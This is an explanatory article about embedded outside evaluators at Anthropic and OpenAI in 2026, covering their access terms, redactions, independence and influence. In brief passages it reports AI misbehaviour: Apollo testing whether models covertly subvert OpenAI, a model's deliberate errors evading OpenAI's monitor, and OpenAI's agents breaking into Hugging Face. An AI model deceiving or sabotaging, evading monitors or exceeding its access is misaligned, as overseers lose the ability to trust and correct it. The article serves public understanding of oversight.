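On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging AI companies to slow the improvement of their models so safety measures could catch up. He also called for outside evaluators to work inside the leading labs and named METR as a suitable one, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he supported independent evaluators with employee-like access. Elon Musk, who controls xAI, also backed the idea, according to IT之家.

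Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the company's plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. The evaluators would verify its safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as the share of AI research that AI performs.

OpenAI began by publishing, ten days after Amodei's essay, four areas it wanted outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle gives the company time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it. Security researchers commonly allow such a delay because an early announcement can help attackers. The delay also means that the public hears about a problem later than the company does.

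### METR's team at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and internal tools, with roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on risk. It does not pay METR for the work.

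Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to let evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions, with as much of the evidence as they can share. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is imperfect because a bank, unlike Anthropic, can't choose its regulator or ask it to leave.

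METR may publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. It can require METR to remove information in what it calls narrow, predefined categories. Сизов lists customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture as examples. METR may describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

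These terms are much better for METR than its earlier ones. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) came out five days after the announcement, but under the earlier terms. The reviewers had only the internal version of one Anthropic report to work from, and Anthropic could have blocked their review or cut any part of it. Anthropic cut nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

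Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. In October it was in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announces agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation gets access to some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, depending on what the assessment needs. The table shows how these pilots differ from the arrangement at Anthropic.

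| Evaluator | Company | Scale | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six people | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Internal tools and systems, roughly as Anthropic's risk team has |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring records, researchers |
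| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests, many past transcripts |
| METR | OpenAI | One training run | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed | Checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, monitoring records |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | A group of researchers | Problems in training that show up inside the model | Model internals |

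Apollo Research will test four claims about OpenAI's models, which Mowshowitz quotes from the announcement. "Subversion" here means covertly working against the developer's intentions.

1. Training did not encourage subversion.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

A single clear case in the internal logs would refute the third claim, but Apollo can't prove the claim by finding no such cases. The strength of that evidence depends on the fourth claim, because a clean log is weak evidence of good behaviour if a model can hide its reasoning. There is already reason to doubt that claim, since OpenAI's monitor missed most of GPT-6 Astra's deliberate errors when the model had instructions to avoid detection.

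Apollo will publish two reports, one on training and one on the other three claims. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. This rule protects OpenAI from employees' careless remarks, but it also gives the company some control over evidence that an embedded evaluator is there to collect.

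Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December. Transluce staff will work on site and examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. They can read raw chains of thought and run some of their own tests on the models. OpenAI approves each team member beforehand. It covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace, but pays neither Transluce nor its staff.

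Transluce can ask for more access during its work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. If they disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or go to the committee directly. The committee will also receive the full, unredacted report.

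Under the agreement, Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. This restriction goes against much of the purpose of embedding. Outsiders can already run some tests on released models, so the public will learn least about the models that only an embedded evaluator can examine.

METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date. It can sample from checkpoints and read training transcripts. Within the agreed access and resources, METR sets its own priorities and chooses its searches and experiments. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on an assessment of the company's monitoring. METR does not accept payment for such work.

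Goodfire's researchers will analyse the model's internals to monitor and debug training, which is a large step up from black-box testing. Their main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish findings as the work progresses. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work could make OpenAI's models safer, but the public should not expect it to be an independent check in the way Apollo's reports might be.

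### How fast is Anthropic improving its models?

The first major result of the work inside Anthropic, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared on 5 November 2026. It assesses whether Anthropic's models are improving faster than before and how much of any acceleration is due to AI. If better models speed up the research that produces the next models, progress could keep accelerating, which would leave people less time to find and fix problems.

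METR had reviewed Anthropic's case on this subject before, without embedded access. In February, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. In a May review, METR (2026) found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey, in which it counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI might speed up research greatly before it could fully automate it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, mostly because of its own tests of the model and because nobody had publicly reported such automation. It could not measure the speed of Anthropic's research for itself.

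METR had access to much more information this time. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees, was at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team started a month before Amodei's essay. It held about 15 interviews, studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, and saw Anthropic's forecasts for a future model.

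METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score. METR found that the score has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that data on unreleased models make it untenable to argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. Someone who looked only at public models could still argue this. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) An earlier estimate in an Anthropic system card was about 1.7, and the newer internal models raised it to 1.9.

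Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. METR could not determine which explanation was right.

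METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, those that a program or language model can grade. It would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Its staff disagreed on some points, and progress on messier work may not have sped up as much. The conclusion is more credible because METR's team, according to Mowshowitz, had not expected a large speedup.

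METR is less certain how much AI contributed. It guessed, from judgement rather than measurement, that AI accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If Anthropic is moving at twice its old rate and the causes simply add up, it would be moving at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. METR was confident that growth in training compute did not explain the change, but other causes probably contributed in late 2025.

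METR also found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, holding Anthropic back. Chan and Huamani report that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, but that Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting it might soon.

### What Anthropic told the public

Alongside its assessment, METR published a review of Anthropic's August report on the same subject. Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR could compare this with the private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that a speed-up of more than two seemed plausible. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR calculated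 from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic has an early warning threshold for risks from automated R&D. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not carry out the assessment. On her reading of it and of Anthropic's safety policy, the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

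An outsider with only the public report could not have found the discrepancy. Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its own central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to two. An evaluator who has read both versions can catch an omission like this and, if the company allows it, tell the public. Anthropic allowed METR to publish this criticism.

### What Anthropic removed

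METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other ...".

This explanation is plausible. Details of how Anthropic trains models faster would be very useful to its competitors, and if they copied its methods, the whole industry might speed up, which Amodei says he wants to avoid. But the cuts also protect Anthropic's commercial position as it prepares to go public, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the removed material was dangerous to publish.

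For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it had announced three weeks earlier. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

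The benchmark index is the main evidence available to the public, although METR relied more on other material. According to Mowshowitz, the redactions also cover much of the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check the finding that matters most for whether the acceleration will continue. Even the full evidence might not settle the question, because much of it had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it.

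### Access and evidence

Cotra (2026) had anticipated this problem in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writing in her own name. She argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies is premature. Auditing works when there is an agreed way to check a claim. There is no agreed method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies don't make structured claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. If the evidence stays private, the public has to trust the evaluator's judgement, and other researchers can't argue about the evidence or develop standards from it.

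METR's assessment fits her description well. It is two and a half people's judgement of ambiguous data after 11 weeks, and it is valuable because nobody else outside Anthropic has had the same data. But if METR made a mistake in the redacted part, nobody outside can find it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, as saying of the October announcement that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Other critics see a conflict of interest in the arrangement and want stronger government regulation instead.

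Anthropic replies that it cannot publish everything, and that evaluators who see the information are better than no outside check. That is a fair reply to someone who opposes embedding evaluators, but not to Cotra, who supports a role for outside evaluators and wants more of the evidence published. Anthropic's own measurements of how much research AI performs and how it allocates computing power partly meet her request. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of the assessment. He suggests that Congress subpoena the full version, which would give lawmakers the evidence without revealing it to Anthropic's competitors.

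The main complaint about OpenAI is that its pilots fall short of what Altman promised. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots and considers all four groups good choices, but argues that the groups do not have employee-level access. He adds that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. Transluce, which has little reason to play down an agreement it has just signed, also describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

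OpenAI presents the pilots as a first phase and as a way of meeting its commitments under a White House safety accord. It has a reasonable argument for giving each group only the access its assessment needs, since this limits leaks and gives the evaluator a clear question. But an evaluator limited to a fixed list of records is less likely than an employee to come across a problem that nobody thought to ask about. METR is free to set its own priorities, which is closer to what Altman described, but only within one training run. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow their pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, using broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details.

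## How independent are the evaluators?

An evaluator working inside a developer learns more than one working outside, but also has more to lose if the company ends the arrangement. An evaluator's independence depends on who pays it, who can cut off its access, who controls what it publishes, whom its staff know and who chooses the questions. An organisation can be more independent in some of these respects than in others. METR, for example, takes no fees from AI companies, but it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff.

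### Who pays

METR relies mainly on donations, but it also accepts free tokens from AI companies, which charge for use of their models by the token. METR uses these tokens for evaluations and for its general research and engineering. The tokens for evaluations are hard to object to, since nobody can test a model without running it. The rest are closer to a subsidy, because METR would otherwise have to buy them or do less work.

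Gyges (2026), who writes an AI newsletter, points out in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that tokens are the labs' main product and that the ones METR accepts would be worth many millions of dollars. Gyges is sure that METR would never resell them, but doesn't think an organisation that accepts them is financially independent.

Gyges also links some of the donations METR has received to Anthropic. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a large funder of AI nonprofits, and its main backers are investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving funded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. Gyges accepts that METR has mostly cut its ties to Coefficient Giving, but says METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient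 Giving paid for. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving meant the money for METR all along, but admits having no proof.

The suspicion about RAND is the weakest part of this argument. The more general concern doesn't depend on anyone having a hidden plan. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* compares safety groups that depend on Anthropic's investors to a research institute that evaluates drugs with a drug company's money. Even if the researchers are honest and the drugs are good, the institute becomes less able to announce that a drug doesn't work. METR's long list of donors should reduce this pressure, but the list gives no amounts, so readers can't tell how much METR depends on any one donor.

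Apollo Research generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it refuses any payment that depends on the outcome and takes no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a developer do not take part in that developer's evaluation. OpenAI also rules out payment that depends on results. It offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in credits for its models, though some decline.

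These rules prevent a developer from buying a particular conclusion, but the evaluator still has an interest in being hired again. A developer can pay in full for a report it dislikes and choose someone else next time. Apollo may face more of this pressure because it has investors and because the labs might also buy its monitoring software.

Large commercial firms have many other clients, so losing one developer's business hurts them less. But they may also work with the developer in other ways. Accenture, one of Anthropic's evaluators, advises businesses on technology. If it earns money by helping them adopt a developer's models, a harsh report on those models could hurt its own sales. The incentives are better when the buyer pays for the evaluation. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for its clients, according to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*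 (Curi, 2026). A client deciding whether to use a system wants to know its faults, though it usually can't give the evaluator access to unreleased systems.

Taxpayers fund the British and American institutes, which therefore have no commercial reason to please a lab. But governments have their own priorities, such as attracting investment or beating foreign competitors, and can change an institute's budget, its director or the risks it studies. The American government has changed its institute's budget and the risks it studies, but has yet to make a lasting change of director. The British institute gives money to METR, so those two evaluators are not entirely independent of each other.

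### Access that a company can withdraw

Anthropic invited METR in and can ask it to leave. Gyges considers this the least important objection, well behind METR's close ties to the company, but adds that METR's staff will know Anthropic can remove them if they become too difficult. A company can't opt out of oversight that the law requires. Gyges thinks Anthropic could at least have signed a contract that gave a real auditor enforceable powers beyond the right to publish.

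A company can limit an evaluation without expelling anyone. It can provide the model late, as OpenAI did when it gave Apollo three days with GPT-6 Astra, or refuse a request for more records. Governments can also interfere. The British institute missed at least one major model after the White House asked American labs to withhold new models from it.

The best evidence that this dependence affects evaluators comes from METR's own account of its early 2026 pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships influenced the pilot's design, including the option for a company to withdraw without outsiders finding out. It also influenced smaller decisions, such as setting a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, trying not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies, and sometimes leaving out an unflattering claim that was "neither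 solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.

METR left out claims that were both weak and beside the point, as any careful editor would, but it lists these omissions among the effects of its relationships. Unflattering claims may therefore have had to pass a stricter test than flattering ones. The lack of comparisons between companies was probably a greater loss to readers. A government or customer would want to know which of the four companies had the weakest safeguards, and METR was better placed than any other outsider to tell them. METR stands by its conclusions and wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose.

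### Control over publication

In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. Under these contracts, an evaluator (the "supplier") could use its work for research or publication only if the use was not commercial and disclosed no confidential information without OpenAI's written permission, and if OpenAI had reviewed and approved it in writing.

The contracts defined confidential information broadly, to include OpenAI's unreleased models, their outputs, and any work the evaluator produced by using them. The results of pre-deployment tests were therefore confidential from the start. A model stopped being "non-public" once OpenAI released it, but the definition also covered separate "versions and snapshots", so results from an early checkpoint could stay confidential even after the finished model was released. In one of the excerpts, the duty of confidentiality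 ended after two years, except for trade secrets.

The terms of the contract were confidential too, so an evaluator that left something out because of them might have needed OpenAI's permission to say why.

OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it lists reports by METR, Apollo and Irregular that were published after such a review. OpenAI has thus let evaluators publish substantial work, but these reports don't show whether it blocked others or whether evaluators softened their criticism because they knew the company would read it first. Nothing in the excerpts limits OpenAI's reasons for refusing approval.

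Later agreements give evaluators more freedom. The four companies in METR's 2026 pilot had no right to approve the public report, which METR called a meaningful improvement. Anthropic can't veto the assessments of the METR team inside the company. The older rule kept a contract's terms secret, but OpenAI has agreed that Apollo Research may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work there. Apollo calls these "meta-transparency" rights and considers them essential to the pilot.

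In these agreements, developers have given up much of their control over evaluators' conclusions but kept a lot of control over the evidence. Despite Anthropic's heavy redactions in November, for example, METR published its view that the company had plausibly crossed its own early warning threshold, which an evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would have left out.

### Friends, spouses and former colleagues

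METR's conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reducing conflicts where possible and disclosing the rest in its assessments of companies. METR has disclosed that some staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, the shared research centre. Gyges appreciates this candour but thinks disclosure is not enough. Under the standards for accountants, an auditor who had lived with or dated the people being audited would generally have a conflict of interest. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if it followed those standards.

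Curi reports a similar objection to METR's investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. That is a good answer for the Hugging Face report, but the marriage could still be a conflict of interest in METR's later work on OpenAI.

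People also move between evaluators and labs. An Anthropic employee recently left for METR. Mikita Balesni helped found Apollo before joining OpenAI, and Jasmine Wang led a team at the British institute before returning to OpenAI. An evaluator who hopes to work at a lab may hesitate to embarrass it. AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and that people from the leading labs are well qualified to test models. This justifies hiring them, but not assigning them to evaluate their friends or recent employers.

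Critics also object to evaluators' ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members consider advanced AI a threat to human survival. If evaluators, donors and lab employees all share this belief, they may overestimate that danger or neglect other dangers without anyone in the group noticing. Some White House officials and AI executives also consider existing evaluators too close to the top companies.

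These two criticisms suggest opposite biases, since friendship might make an evaluator too lenient and fear of AI might make it too harsh. METR's November review of Anthropic doesn't clearly show either bias. METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe was low, but was less willing to say that AI had not yet dramatically sped up research. One review can't rule out bias, though, and readers can't check the redacted evidence behind this one.

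### Who chooses the questions

An honest evaluator can still give a misleading picture if the developer decides what it examines, because the developer can leave its most worrying practices out of the agreement. OpenAI's embedded pilots each have an agreed subject, and METR can set its own priorities only within a single training run.

Under principles for embedded evaluations that Apollo Research published in September 2026, the developer makes a specific claim about safety, and the evaluator tries to verify or falsify it and reports the result publicly. Because the claim is specific, the developer can't reinterpret it after seeing the evidence. But a developer might make only claims it expects to be verified, so evaluators would also need to be able to propose claims. Apollo calls the principles a minimal starting point and warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators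 lack access or resources, or if their findings barely influence the developer's decisions.

Evaluators also have preferences about what to study. METR and Apollo both concentrate on the risk of people losing control of AI, which few other organisations are equipped to study. Eric Syphard, head of AI at Booz Allen, told Curi that many evaluations measure only performance, and not, for example, how often a model writes software with security flaws or how much its answers to the same kind of prompt vary. His company sells evaluations, so he has an interest in pointing this out, but his examples would matter to most business customers.

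GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, recommends starting with how a developer monitors its internal agents, what security controls and permissions apply to them, and how well its models are aligned. GovAI wants these assessments to be continuous, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. A company would find it harder to prepare for continuous assessment than for a short visit, and a regular schedule would make it easier to notice a missing report.

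### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators rely on employees to explain the records and tell them where to look. In late September 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Balesni and Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact for it.

OpenAI said the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. Early press reports said the company suspected them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. On 9 October, OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The company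 also denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally but not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

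In the open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argue that OpenAI was still developing its internal policies while the investigation was under way. They say Korbak made every effort to follow the policies as they stood, and that the investigation needed close contact with outsiders to build trust. Balesni was working on commitments between companies to keep models' reasoning readable. He says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

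Wang's case seems to have had little to do with METR. She had access to an executive's email for recruiting, and says the IT department failed to remove that access when she asked. She accidentally opened a sensitive message and says she reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking information about Astra to the press.

Both accounts could be partly true, since Korbak may have broken a rule about what he could share while doing his job. As of 9 October OpenAI had not disclosed its specific reasons, so outsiders could not judge whether the dismissals were fair. A company has good reason to enforce confidentiality, especially when it is about to give more outsiders access. But if employees don't know what they may tell an evaluator, the cautious ones will say less, and the evaluator may miss information without ever knowing it.

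Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. They also feared that the company would use the dismissals to end or narrow its work with METR. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November, but the access falls short of what Altman had promised in September.

### Are evaluators like auditors or bank supervisors?

Gyges rejects the comparison with bank supervisors, which Amodei and Anthropic have both made. METR can only publish its findings or leave. Bank supervisors work for the government and can order a bank to change its practices, and people who lie to them can go to prison.

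METR also has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Gyges concludes that METR could not even record what Anthropic is doing, let alone control it. This is a strong argument against treating METR as a general supervisor, but a small team can still check particular claims. For example, METR's few staff inside Anthropic caught the omission in the company's public wording about the speed of its research.

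Financial auditors are a closer comparison, because a company chooses and pays its own auditor. Being paid by the company under review therefore doesn't by itself disqualify an evaluator. But the law requires large companies to have their accounts audited, auditors may not own shares in their clients, and in the United States a public board inspects the audit firms. In 2002, after Enron collapsed, Congress also restricted the consulting that auditors may do for their clients. Enron's auditor had earned more from consulting for the company than from auditing it. AI evaluators have no equivalent set of rules and can mostly decide for themselves which conflicts of interest are acceptable.

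Auditors also check a company's figures against detailed accounting standards. Cotra objects to the word "auditing" because no similar standards exist for AI.

METR has never presented itself as the kind of supervisor that Gyges says it can't be. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said it had not intended to claim that it provided meaningful oversight or accountability. Much of Gyges's argument is therefore about how Amodei described METR, though Gyges also blames METR for not correcting Amodei. Cotra, who works at METR, publicly questioned the language of auditing nine days after Gyges's essay, but she was speaking for herself.

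### Proposed rules

The most detailed public list of conditions comes from an open letter of 18 September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed it, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. So did people from METR, SecureBio and Transluce, whose organisations would benefit from better terms. The letter has five conditions:

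- **Independence.** Developers should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant commercial business with it, and its pay should not depend on its findings. The evaluator keeps full editorial control and discloses its conflicts.
- **Variety.** Each developer should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them explain where they disagree.
- **Transparency.** Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and be able to speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property, within a limited time.
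- **Protection from retaliation.** A company should not be able to punish an evaluator for an unflattering conclusion, whether by suing it or by leaving it without funding.
- **Access.** Evaluators should get what the company's own senior risk assessors get, including private conversations with staff.

The first condition allows Apollo's fees but could exclude a consulting firm that also sells services based on the developer's models. Anthropic and OpenAI have each largely met the second by working with several groups. In METR's November assessments, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which is broader than the letter allows on transparency. But the letter's exception for intellectual property is also broad and might cover much of what Anthropic actually removed.

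Protection from retaliation is probably the hardest condition to meet. Although a contract can rule out a lawsuit, it can't easily force a company to invite the same evaluator back. Long agreements and funding that doesn't depend on any one developer would help.

The signatories want conditions like these to become standard, enforced terms. They cite AEF-1, an existing standard for outside evaluations, as one example of how to write such terms down. They name METR's 2026 pilot, SecureBio's principles and a Transluce mental health evaluation as early uses of AEF-1. METR's pilot still allowed companies to leave silently, so adopting a standard doesn't by itself give an evaluator much bargaining power. The AI Evaluator Forum letter acknowledges that far more work is needed.

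Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest and publish the result. METR could do this without anyone's permission, and it would be much cheaper than a new regulator. The review would also test METR's disclosures, which readers currently have to take on trust.

Elon Musk has proposed that American and Chinese labs review each other's models. Rival labs have the skill and computing power that many evaluators lack, and no reason to be lenient. However, they would have an interest in finding fault and in learning a competitor's secrets.

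All of these proposals depend on developers agreeing to them. Henry Papadatos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI and signed the open letter, told Curi that goodwill is not enough to base public transparency on. Some critics go further and think voluntary testing mainly improves the companies' public image. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* makes this argument. One reader replied that a law is easier to pass when the organisations that could enforce it already exist, since lawmakers would only need to make the labs work with them.

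## Do the results change what companies and governments do?

Outside evaluators' findings have led developers to correct reports, redesign tests and repair safeguards. There is no clear public case of a developer cancelling a major release because of such a finding. The EU and California now have laws relevant to outside testing, but companies still have a lot of freedom to decide how much of it to accept.

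### A passage in a system card

The smallest effect an evaluation has is a passage in the system card. Customers can read what the evaluator found, but the developer doesn't have to act on it. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-6 Astra and reported Apollo's view that the model's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment.

Industry guidance leaves these decisions to the company. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes a process in which a developer's own staff assess what a model can do and then its safeguards. Outsiders may support either stage "where appropriate".

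### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR has reviewed several of them. In March, METR (2026) reviewed one on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. It wrote one version of its review for the report as it stood on 11 February and another for a revised draft that it expected Anthropic to publish.

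In May, METR agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found the company's evidence inadequate. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains why.

Opus 4.6 did too well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for them to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. The lowest answer employees could choose was a chance below 50%. That answer covered estimates of both 1% and 49%, so even a unanimous result could not show that the risk was very low.

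Five people initially gave other answers. Anthropic followed up with them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly said so. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed these employees hard, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. It also thought the wording might have nudged people towards reassuring answers, since the questions in one table were about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

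METR's other main objection was that AI could speed up research enormously without fully automating it, for example by running every experiment and analysing the results while people only chose the direction.

METR sent Anthropic a list of its disagreements on 25 March and a draft review on 14 April. It expected Anthropic to correct the report by disclosing the missing answer and specifying that the survey had asked only about "modest" improvements to the scaffold. METR wrote an updated review that assumed these corrections and dropped two objections. Four significant objections and three minor ones remained, because rewording the report could not fix the survey or the argument. METR advises readers to use the original review, which covers the report as METR first received it.

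Anthropic later made some changes in the direction METR wanted. METR had recommended that Anthropic publish more early indicators of AI progress, such as its spending on research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists a new threshold for automated AI research and new rules on redacting and reviewing such reports. Anthropic also estimated how much AI was speeding up its work, a measure closer to the danger METR had described. But the company was already monitoring for acceleration in February, so it might have made these changes anyway.

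In October, METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic had argued that the risk was low, based on eight claims about what its models could do covertly, whether they had harmful tendencies, and whether safeguards would catch them. The reviewers, Jurkovic and colleagues, also guessed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

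A company can't reuse this kind of agreement for long. If a model is safe mostly because it isn't capable enough to do serious harm, each gain in capability weakens the case for its safety, and better monitoring or alignment would have to compensate.

### How outsiders checked the gpt-oss tests

OpenAI made larger changes in 2025 after outsiders reviewed an experiment in which the company trained its open-weight gpt-oss models to find out how dangerous an attacker could make them.

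The reviewers were METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. They read a draft of OpenAI's paper, records of test runs, and unpublished details of the training data and scaffolds. They had an hour to question the researchers. According to the gpt-oss system card, the reviewers made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers marked as highly urgent.

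Several of the changes made the simulated attacker stronger or the test results harder to misread. OpenAI added training data on fixing laboratory procedures and wrote a new troubleshooting test whose answers the model could not have seen. It switched to the current version of SecureBio's virology test, tried a stronger scaffold on the hacking tasks, and separated refusals from real failures. It also stated how much money, data and skill it assumed an attacker would have.

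OpenAI turned down three urgent recommendations and published its reasons:

- **Use the stronger scaffold on every test.** OpenAI had tried it on some tests and expected little gain from running the rest again.
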